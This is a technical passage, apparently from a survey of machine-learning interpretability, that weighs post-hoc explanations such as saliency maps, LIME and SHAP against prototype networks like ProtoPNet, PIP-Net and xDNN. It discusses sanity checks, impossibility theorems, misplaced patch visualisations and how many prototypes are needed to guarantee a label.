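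Rudin objects that saliency maps leave too much out. In her example, two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. Each map shows which region mattered but not how the network used it, so the explanation for "husky" would work equally well for "flute". Researchers usually print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. To explain "flute", a prototype network would have to show a piece of a flute next to the part of the dog that matched it best, and the user could see how poor the match was.

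ProtoPNet's prototypes and similarities produce its class score, so Rudin describes them as "the actual computations of the model" rather than as an explanation made afterward.

The claim that a separate explanation must be wrong is too strong, because it treats every explanation as a stand-alone predictor. An explanation can account exactly for one prediction without being able to predict other cases. When the explanation is a second model that imitates the black box, a user can also run both on the same case to see whether they give the same label. The COMPAS objection still holds after this check, because two models can base the same label on different information.

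*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defends a milder version of the argument. Post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so the finished model isn't guaranteed to contain quantities an explanation can use. Tests of post-hoc methods can support this version by showing how often and how badly the methods fail.

### Maps that survive random weights

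Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. A map that explains the trained network should change when the learned weights are replaced. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

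In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels for over 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced images very similar to some of the saliency maps. Looks are therefore a poor way to judge a map, because one that traces the outline of a bird will seem sensible whatever the network computed.

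*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but doesn't prove that it is faithful. The husky and flute maps could depend on the weights and still be uninformative.

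### Hiding a biased rule

SHAP, another popular post-hoc method, estimates how much a feature contributes by measuring how the output changes on average when the feature's value becomes known. Like LIME, it runs the black box on altered inputs, which may not resemble any real case.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They built a classifier that first guesses whether an input is real or an altered copy, and then picks one of two rules:

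e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. For 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data, f predicted high risk from race alone, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. In a dataset of loan applicants, where f used only gender, the figures were 91% for LIME and 85% for SHAP.

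The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on every real test case. The version built to fool SHAP matched the rule in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, so hiding the bias from SHAP changed some of the decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* still shows that an explanation from either method that reveals no bias is weak evidence that a model is fair, at least when its developer has a motive to deceive.

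A prototype model would not solve the regulator's problem if the regulator can only send in cases and read the answers, because a dishonest developer could attach any pictures to those answers. A regulator who has the complete model can recompute the scores, but could also find Slack and colleagues' hidden switch, so the protection comes largely from access to the model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that a developer doesn't need a hidden switch, since there are many defensible ways to compute a local explanation and the developer can choose the most convenient one. It concludes that outsiders would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

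### What attributions cannot reveal

Honest developers face a different problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each feature a number for its contribution, and examines whether a user can infer from these numbers how the model would react to a change in the input. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

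The problem appears in a model f with one feature, when the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness requires the feature's contribution to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between 0 and 1.

- Suppose f(0) = 0, and f equals 5 everywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The contribution is 5, but small changes to the feature have no effect.
- Suppose f(0) = 3, and f climbs from 1 at x = 0.8 through 3 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 1.2. The contribution is 0, but small changes have a large effect.

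Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for models flexible enough to take such shapes, which include ordinary neural networks, every rule for reading the contributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging every model that responds to a feature, it also has an 80% chance, or arbitrarily close to it, of flagging some models that don't respond to the feature. Flagging 80% of models at random, without looking at the contributions, would do just as well.

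This is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about maps of larger regions, and they didn't include Grad-CAM.

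As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues also propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 queries would detect the effect of a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Such querying is itself a post-hoc method, so the theorem counts against a particular kind of summary, not against every attempt to study a finished model.

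*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) comes closer to Rudin's general claim. In its setup, a user knows what type of function a model is and has seen its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient at one point is uninformative if the function is known only to be differentiable, because the function can still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if the user also knows that the function is simple, for example that it changes slowly or that the tree is shallow. A gradient explanation can also be informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

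Their proofs concern tabular data and don't mention prototypes, but the reasoning seems to carry over. A ProtoPNet explanation gives the similarity scores for one photograph. If the backbone could be any complicated function, those scores place little restriction on its output for another photograph, even a slightly altered copy of the first. Knowing all the prototypes and weights restricts the last steps of the calculation, which is more than LIME offers, but it doesn't make the backbone simple.

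*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The instability arises because equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated group. If a bird's red head and striped back always occur together, one network may use the head and another the back, so faithful explanations of the two have to differ. Building the explanation into the model can't remove this disagreement, since two prototype networks could also learn different parts.

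### In defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. They note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI's output came with a saliency map. They also cite experiments in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse or made people more likely to defer to the machine, so the benefit depends on the setting.

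Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random punctuation shows that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. But a radiologist may not need full faithfulness. A rough explanation is enough to notice that a network relied on a label in the corner of an X-ray. Rudin acknowledges that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the fault in a network that had picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the argument from fidelity, but it also concedes that an explanation sometimes makes it clear that a network misjudged an object because it used the wrong part of the image.

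Another reply is that researchers can measure how wrong an explanation is, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls for explanations with stated and tested bounds. Such testing requires agreement on what to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two such measures are sufficiency, which checks whether the output stays the same when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether the output changes when those features are removed.

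Suppose a network recognises a woodpecker if an image shows either the whole head or the whole wing. An explanation that highlights the head is sufficient for the prediction, but removing the head changes nothing because the wing is still there. If an explanation highlights half the head and half the wing, removing both halves destroys the prediction, but keeping only those halves doesn't preserve it. Both tests, keeping the highlighted parts and removing them, are sound, and a user has to decide which one matters for their purpose.

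The most practical argument for post-hoc methods is that they work on models already in use. A hospital that has bought a classifier can apply LIME to it the same day. Replacing the classifier with a ProtoPNet requires training images, computing time and a new round of testing. The explanations would also describe the new model, so anyone who wants to know why the old one made a mistake would still need a post-hoc method.

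### What the similarity scores guarantee

The final objection concerns the prototype model itself, which is transparent only after the backbone. Its calculation has three steps:

z = f(x), where the backbone f turns the photograph x into features

s = the similarity of z to each prototype

class scores = W s, where W is the table of weights

In the last step, a reader who has all the similarities and weights can reproduce every class score, and hence the label, with a calculator. If the similarity to the head prototype in the woodpecker example were zero and the others stayed the same, the class score would be exactly 7.669 points lower. LIME doesn't guarantee this, because its weights belong to a different model from the one being explained. The similarities are also calculated from the features with a short formula, although its inputs are long lists of numbers.

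Nothing comparable is true of the first step. The two crops show that the head in the new photograph is close to the stored head in the latent space, but not whether the red cap, the shape of the beak or a blurred background made them match. A user can only guess the reason from the pictures. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps applies here as well.

The opaque part is also much larger than the rest of the model. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) report that ResNet-34, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has 21.8 million parameters. The 2,000 prototypes, at 128 numbers each, and the 400,000 weights add about 656,000 parameters, or around 3% as many.

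The last step of an ordinary ResNet can also be inspected. It averages each feature map over the picture, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds them up, so the class scores follow exactly from the features. But nothing indicates what each feature stands for. ProtoPNet ties each term of the sum to a patch of a known photograph. This is a real improvement, but it labels the terms without explaining how the network computed them. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that when a network computes feature contributions as an intermediate step and builds its prediction from them, the contributions may still reflect spurious correlations or complicated interactions unless further constraints apply.

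The phrase "the actual computations of the model" accurately describes the similarities and weights, but not the pictures, which illustrate lists of numbers. It also covers only the end of the calculation. Experiments on whether the highlighted patches account for the similarity scores address a separate question.

### One set of rules, two roles

xDNN shows how little of a model has to be transparent for its developers to call it explainable, since everything before the comparison with prototypes happens inside the frozen VGG-16. Its rules are nevertheless not a post-hoc explanation, because xDNN discards VGG-16's own classification layer and the rules produce the label. They are faithful to that last decision, but they can't explain why VGG-16 gives two road scenes similar features.

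Suppose VGG-16's original classification layer chose the label, and xDNN's nearest prototype were displayed beside it as the reason. The prototypes, distances and rules could all be the same as before, but they would be a post-hoc explanation, and possibly a false one. A prototype-based explanation is inherent only if the prototypes determine the prediction.

Researchers have used xDNN in this second role. Lancaster University describes a project in which xDNN approximates a deep reinforcement learning model, a network that has learned by trial and error which action to take. One of the related papers concerns the actions of self-driving cars. In outline, a classifier can imitate such a network if an engineer records the situations the network encounters and the action it outputs in each, then treats the actions as classes. The result is a set of rules such as "IF the situation resembles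 prototype 1 OR prototype 2 THEN brake".

Rudin's objections fully apply to these rules. Suppose the driving network brakes when the gap to the car in front is shrinking fast, which in the recorded trips mostly happens when the gap is already small. Rules based only on the size of the gap would reproduce most of the network's decisions but give the wrong reason for them. They would also fail to predict braking in the dangerous case where a large gap is closing quickly. If engineers let the rules drive the car instead, the explanations would be faithful because the rules would be the model, but the car might drive worse.

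### Prototypes from a finished classifier

Two recent methods blur the line from the other side. They add prototypes to a trained network without changing any of its predictions.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, start from an ordinary classifier that averages its feature channels over the picture and multiplies the averages v by a table of weights A. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, so the training images that activate it most have little in common. EPIC mixes the channels into new ones with an invertible matrix U and adjusts the weights to cancel the effect:

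new channels = U v

class scores = (A U⁻¹)(U v) = A v

Suppose the average channel values are 4 and 2 and a class weights them by 2 and 3, for a score of 8 + 6 = 14. If U replaces the two channels with their sum and difference, the new values are 6 and 2, the adjusted weights are 2.5 and −0.5, and the score is still 15 − 1 = 14.

Training changes only U. It aims for purity, meaning that where one channel responds most strongly, the others should be close to zero. If p is the list of channel values at that place, the purity of channel k is p_k/‖p‖, which equals 1 when only channel k is active. Training begins with the 100 images that activate each channel most and gradually narrows these to five, which become the channel's prototypes. To explain a label, EPIC shows the prototypes of the channels that contributed most to the score. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate both with and without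 EPIC.

EPIC contradicts the claim that a separate explanation must be wrong, because its contributions add up exactly to the original classifier's score. They don't replace the classifier, since they still need its backbone. But more than one explanation can be exact. In the example, the score of 14 was split into 8 + 6 before the change and 15 − 1 after it, and other choices of U would give other splits with the same total. Purity is a sensible reason to prefer one split because it makes the explanation easier to read, but it doesn't show how the network "really" divides its evidence. The display also omits the smaller and negative terms, so the user sees only part of the exact sum.

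Deleting EPIC's five prototype images would leave every score unchanged, so one might object that the prototypes play no part in the prediction. The same objection applies to PIP-Net, whose prototypes are also channels, yet researchers class it as inherently interpretable. The main difference is that PIP-Net trains its backbone to produce readable channels, while EPIC uses the features already in its backbone.

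Tan and colleagues split the weights of a finished classifier in another way. Each class has a list of weights v, one for each channel. They want to write it as a sum of a few part prototypes:

v = p̃₁ + p̃₂ + ... + p̃_k

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the features of the class's training images and apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates them as sums of k recurring patterns. Since the patterns can only add and never cancel, they tend to correspond to parts such as heads, bellies and wings.
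2. Scale the patterns so that their sum comes as close as possible to v.
3. Divide the remainder among the patterns, so that the sum equals v exactly. An optimisation chooses the shares so that each one highlights roughly the same regions as the pattern it joins.

Suppose v is (5, 3, 2) and the scaled patterns are (5, 0, 0) for a head and (0, 3, 0) for a wing. Subtracting both patterns from v leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). If three quarters of the remainder goes to the head and the rest to the wing, the final prototypes are (5, 0, 1.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), which add up to v.

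The readable parts capture only a fraction of what the classifier uses. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 and three prototypes per class, the scaled patterns alone classified 16.4% of images correctly. After the third step, accuracy returned to the original 75.1%. With ten prototypes, the patterns alone reached 28.4%. The sum becomes exact because each part also carries a share of the remainder, which the patterns missed. A user who sees a heat map labelled "head" can't tell the pattern from the remainder.

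Even so, Tan and colleagues' post-hoc prototypes compare well with trained ones. On CUB with a ResNet-34, 62.3% of them matched the same body part from one photograph to the next, compared with 15.1% of ProtoPNet's. Their heat maps also add up to the class score. In ProtoPNet, only one of the highlighted cells in each map contributes to the score after max pooling, so its heat maps account for the score less completely.

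Tan and colleagues call their explanations faithful because they satisfy axioms that include completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns slightly different forms of the same two properties. The claim is consistent with the theorem because the class score is a linear function of the last feature map, and for a linear function the contributions do show how the output would respond to a change. As with ProtoPNet and xDNN, the guarantee covers only changes to that feature map. Changes to the photograph pass through the backbone first, and the prototypes can't show how they will affect its output.

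## Do the patches and prototypes shown account for the decision?

A ProtoPNet explanation marks a box on the photograph and shows a few prototypes beside it. A similarity score can depend on pixels far outside the box, and the prototypes not shown may be enough to change the label. The explanation therefore doesn't establish that the pixels in the box produced the match or that the matches shown produced the label, though users will naturally conclude both.

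### How much of the photograph one patch depends on

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect its numbers. A convolutional layer computes each cell from a small window of the previous layer, usually 3 by 3 cells. One such layer gives a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels, and a second widens it to 5 by 5. Pooling layers speed up the growth, because they halve the grid and every later window then spans twice as many pixels. Each layer widens the field as follows:

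new width = old width + (window width − 1) × step

The step is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer below. In the last block of VGG-16 it is 16 pixels, so each 3 by 3 convolution adds 32 pixels to the width. Each cell of the final 7 by 7 grid has a receptive field of 212 by 212 pixels, almost the whole 224 by 224 photograph. For cells near the edges, part of this square falls outside the photograph, which lowers the average share of the photograph that a receptive field covers. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) report an average of 52.5% for VGG-16 and 100% for most backbones in earlier prototype networks.

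ProtoPNet's software draws the box without accounting for any of this. It enlarges the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, as if each cell depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network to prove that this can mark the wrong place. Their input is a 3 by 3 picture in which only the top-left pixel is on. Each of two convolutional layers copies the value one step up and to the left, so the signal moves down and to the right. The second layer also skips every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with only the bottom-right cell active. The enlarged map therefore highlights the bottom-right corner, although the top-left pixel caused the activation.

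Nobody would train a network like this, so the example proves that the drawing can fail but not that it usually does. A pixel inside the receptive field may also matter very little. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, blackened the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest for a prototype. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell by 80% on average before 2% of the image was black. With VGG-19, the same drop required blackening about 7% of the image. Black spots are unusual input and may disrupt the network in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a score can depend mainly on a small area even when every pixel could affect it, and the box is useful if it marks that area.

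### Changing the picture outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prototype's similarity score depends only on the pixels in its box. For each CUB test photograph, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew its box, here around the top 10% of the enlarged map. They then left the box untouched and altered the rest of the picture in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not change. Noise and image compression, by contrast, alter the box as well.

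They measured how far the box moves, how much the similarity score drops, how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy the model loses. The box shift is 0% if the old and new boxes coincide and 100% if they don't overlap. "Retrained" means the version of each model that Sacha and colleagues selected after applying their remedy.

| Model | Box shift | Drop in similarity | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy before → after |
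|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
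| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell by almost a quarter even though the pixels in the box stayed the same. The scores of TesNet, a related network that projects each patch onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance, fell far less. Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's special loss terms and found it just as robust, so they attribute the difference to its similarity function. ProtoPNet's logarithm probably contributes, because near a perfect match a small movement in latent space lowers the score sharply. The woodpecker's head prototype, for example, scored 6.499. A 23.7% drop, to 4.96, would only require the squared distance to grow from 0.0014 to 0.007.

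ProtoTree's similarities dropped by only 6.5%, yet it lost the most accuracy. A small change can have a large effect in a tree, because a similarity that falls below the cut-off sends the photograph down another branch.

The remedy has two parts. One is a loss term that penalises any difference between the activation maps from two passes through the network, one with the full photograph and one with everything outside the highlighted region masked. The other covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the drop in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6% before the attack and 77.0% after it. Both accuracies are better than with the combined remedy, but the rectangles alone did not do better on the other measures. The loss term lengthens training by about 40%.

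These figures come from an attack, and few real backgrounds would mislead the network so effectively. They show that the surroundings can alter a match, but not how much the surroundings contributed to the match in the original photograph. A step-by-step search may also miss the most damaging change, so the surroundings could alter a match more than a low figure suggests. The retrained networks have learned to rely less on the surroundings, but their receptive fields are as large as before.

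### Networks with smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues reduce the receptive field itself. Their network, PixPNet, takes its latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each patch depends on a limited part of the photograph. An algorithm calculates exactly which pixels can affect each patch, and the display marks that whole region. To draw a heat map, PixPNet gives each pixel the highest similarity of any patch whose receptive field contains it.

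This makes it certain that no pixel outside the marked region affected the patch. It doesn't show which pixels inside the region mattered, so it is more informative when the region is small.

| Backbone, cut off at | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
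| ResNeXt, third block | 100% | 81.8% |

A receptive field of 9.7% is equivalent to a square of about 70 by 70 pixels, which could plausibly hold a bird's head. At 52.5%, the square would be 162 pixels wide and often hold the whole bird. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts, but their most accurate version has a receptive field of 100%, so it doesn't guarantee that localisation. The version that isolates parts is 6.4 points less accurate.

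They also compared their heat maps with the enlarged ones. Starting from random pixels, they restored the photograph's pixels in order of importance according to each map, until the similarity score returned to its original value. With the smallest VGG-13 version, this took 13% of the pixels using their map and 84% using the enlarged map. The enlarged map misses important pixels even in a network where each patch depends on a small area.

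### Redrawing the prototypes

Other researchers keep ProtoPNet as it is and replace the enlarged map with one that traces the similarity score back through the backbone. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, call their version prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP. It works backwards in three steps:

1. It assigns the whole similarity score to the best-matching cell of the grid and zero to the other cells.
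2. It divides that score among the cell's numbers and gives larger shares to those closest to the prototype's. If two numbers have squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, the first gets four times as much as the second.
3. It passes the shares back through the backbone, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed, until they reach the pixels.

In the convolutional layers, PRP counts only positive contributions, so its maps leave out evidence against the match.

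Gautam and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on traffic signs after adding a small yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The network then recognised every test stop sign that had the square but only 6.5% of those without it. Judging by ProtoPNet's pictures, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might have picked up part of the square. Deleting both reduced accuracy on the marked signs to 21.6%. But when the researchers retrained only the last layer, accuracy on marked signs rose to 88.8%, while on clean signs it stayed at 38.2%. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore have carried information about the square, although their pictures didn't show it.

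In a milder version of the experiment, half the training stop signs had the square. PRP maps highlighted it for all ten prototypes, though weakly for three of them. ProtoPNet's enlarged maps highlighted broad areas near the square and suggested that only two prototypes were at fault, but deleting those two made no difference to accuracy on marked signs. A user who relied on the enlarged maps would have believed that the fault affected only those two prototypes, when it affected most of the ten.

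Xu-Darme and colleagues compared PRP with SmoothGrads, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph. They blackened up to 2% of the pixels, in the order each map suggested, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. A lower figure means that the map found pixels that mattered more. These are the averages for test photographs, with ResNet-50 as the backbone:

| Model and data | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random pixels |
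|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On cropped images of birds, ProtoPNet's usual visualization is rough but far better than chance. ProtoTree's visualization is barely better than picking pixels at random. Cropping probably explains much of the difference, because a misplaced box is still likely to land on the bird when the bird fills the frame.

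The drawing error can also make a model look worse than it is. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background (less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird), compared with 0.5% with PRP. Some of the sky and leaves in published ProtoTree paths may therefore come from the drawing error rather than from the model relying on background. For ProtoPNet with the same backbone, the share fell only from 2.1% to 1.4%.

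However, PRP is not always better than the enlarged map. In Carmichael and colleagues' pixel-restoring test, PRP needed 25% of the pixels on a shortened ResNet-18, compared with 97% for the enlarged map. On a shortened ResNet-50, PRP needed 100%, compared with 98% for the enlarged map.

Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Their method, ProtoPFaith, gives each pixel a share of the distance between a photograph and a prototype. These shares add up to the difference between that distance and the one for a baseline picture. The values in ProtoPNet's heat maps don't add up in this way, and the box also cuts off pixels that may have contributed. ProtoPFaith also requires dropping the logarithm from the similarity score, so that class scores become weighted sums of distances.

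In a test that removes important pixels and measures the effect, ProtoPFaith beat ProtoPNet's maps by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment. A ratio this large may only mean that the score for ProtoPNet's maps was close to zero. Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of axioms that includes completeness and linearity, the properties in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem. A pixel's Shapley value can therefore be an exact share of the distance without showing what a small change to that pixel would do.

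### Post-hoc maps for an interpretable model

PRP, SmoothGrads and Shapley values are all post-hoc methods, so replacing one with another changes the picture but not the similarity score or the label. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) use PRP to draw the prototypes of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net in their software library, and they describe this step as a saliency method. The pictures therefore come from a post-hoc method, even though these models are promoted as not needing post-hoc explanation.

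ProtoPNet's original procedure for drawing patches was also post-hoc, so the newer methods replace a crude post-hoc step with a better one. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks with convolutional backbones are "currently not inherently self-explainable", partly because distance in latent space may not match what people consider similar.

That verdict is fair for the pictures but too harsh for the scores, which a user can still add up exactly. A PRP map also has a narrower task than a Grad-CAM map, because it explains only one term of a class score. But it needs the same tests as any other saliency map, and the results above show that it can fail them. PixPNet avoids this problem because its architecture determines the regions, but it gives a less specific answer or classifies less accurately.

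### How many comparisons guarantee a label

Even perfectly drawn patches would not explain a label if the display left out prototypes that could reverse it. Soria and colleagues measure this gap by revealing similarity scores, highest first, until the label is certain. The result is one kind of abductive latent explanation, their term for a set of facts about a photograph's latent features that guarantees its label:

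for every image x: if the facts hold for f(x), then the label of x is c

Here f is the backbone and c is the label of the original photograph. The explanation is minimal if dropping any one fact would break the guarantee. Earlier research applied the same definition to pixels, but checking it was very slow, and a list of pixels means little to a reader.

Suppose a network has two classes, heron and stork, with three prototypes each. It scores each class by adding up the image's similarities to that class's prototypes only.

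| Class | Similarities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 5.0, 4.0, 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Stork | 3.2, 2.8, 2.0 | 8.0 |

The network picks heron, and the two best matches are both heron prototypes. Showing only those two would look convincing but would not guarantee the label. If the reader knows only that the hidden scores are no higher than 4.0, the third heron prototype could score 0 and all three stork prototypes could score 4.0, and stork would win by 12 to 9. Revealing the next score, 3.2, lowers stork's highest possible total to 3.2 + 3.2 + 3.2 = 9.6, which is still more than 9. Revealing the 2.8 as well lowers it to 3.2 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 8.8, which is less than 9. The reader therefore needs four of the six scores to be certain of the label, including two that are evidence for stork.

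This method treats the hidden scores as independent, although the geometry of latent space rules out many combinations. If a patch is 0.2 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 away from a second, the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.2 away from the second. With ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype must then lie between 0.53 and 0.94, even if that score is hidden. But such limits apply to one patch at a time, and a photograph has 49 patches. On CUB, explanations built this way needed an average of 671 patch-prototype pairs for correctly labelled images and all 98,000 for wrongly labelled ones.

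Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other networks. This table gives the average number of prototypes they had to reveal, highest scores first, to guarantee a label:

| Network | Birds (CUB) | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
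| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

Each Gaussian prototype has its own spread, so the same distance can count as a close match for one prototype and a poor match for another.

PIP-Net does best on birds, but it still needs 18 prototypes on average to guarantee its prediction, although only four usually support the predicted class. The standard deviation is 38, so some photographs need far more. A different method works better for flowers and for cats and dogs. It starts with every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. No PIP-Net prototype can have a presence above 1, which limits how much the hidden prototypes can add to rival classes. This method reduces the averages to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for cats and dogs. Few, non-negative weights therefore reduce the number of prototypes needed for a guarantee, as Soria and colleagues point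 out, but when they revealed the highest scores first, no network had the shortest explanations on all three datasets.

The number of prototypes needed also depends on how clear the case is. In the 2025 experiments, explaining a correctly labelled car took only 12 of ProtoPNet's prototypes, close to the ten that a display might contain, while explaining a wrongly labelled one took 141. For flowers, the figures were 194 and 526. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a large explanation as a warning that the prediction is uncertain, which would be useful even if nobody read the explanation.

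A guaranteed explanation covers only photographs that produce the same similarity scores. Sacha and colleagues' attack changes those scores without changing the pixels in the box, so two photographs with identical pixels in every box can get different labels without violating the guarantee.

An explanation can fully account for a decision even if its pictures highlight the wrong parts of the image. When ProtoTree follows one branch at a time, the eight or so tests on the path completely determine the label, so the path is a short and sufficient explanation. But ProtoTree's usual pictures are hardly better than chance at showing where in the image those tests apply.

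### What this means for xDNN

xDNN has no box to misplace. Its features come from a fully connected layer, so each of the 4,096 numbers can depend on the entire photograph, and the user sees entire photographs. The display makes no false claim about location because it makes no claim at all. To find out which part of a road scene made it match a stored one, someone would have to apply a post-hoc method to the similarity score, with all the difficulties that PRP and its rivals have on ProtoPNet. A saliency map of the stored photograph would have a further flaw, because xDNN generally compares averaged features and not those of the photograph itself.

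xDNN passes the sufficiency test easily, since its highest similarity score always settles the label, even if prototypes have separate scales. But the guarantee rests on knowing that no other score is higher, so the user has to trust the software's search through all the prototypes or repeat it.

The winning match also doesn't show how close the decision was. A photograph that scores 0.89 for one class and 0.88 for another gets the same one-prototype explanation as one that scores 0.89 and 0.20. ProtoPNet's guaranteed explanations grow when the classes are close, which at least alerts the reader, while xDNN's explanations always contain a single prototype unless the display adds the runner-up.

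## Does "looks like" mean the same to the network and to a person?

Suppose the box marks exactly the right pixels and the display leaves out no prototype that matters. The user still sees two crops and a number, and will read the number as a measure of how alike the crops look. That reading is safe only if the network and the user find the same things alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state this as a condition that ProtoPNet must meet to be interpretable:

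two patches look similar to the network ⇔ two patches look similar to a person

The network's similarity scores can disagree with a person's judgment in two ways. In a strange match, the network gives a high score to patches that a person finds quite different. In a missed match, the network gives a low score to patches that a person finds alike.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue for the condition by comparing the network with a human speaker. When someone says one bird's head resembles another's, the listener understands only if both people find the heads similar for the same reasons. If the network's basis for similarity differs from the user's, the user would have to make sense of the latent features.

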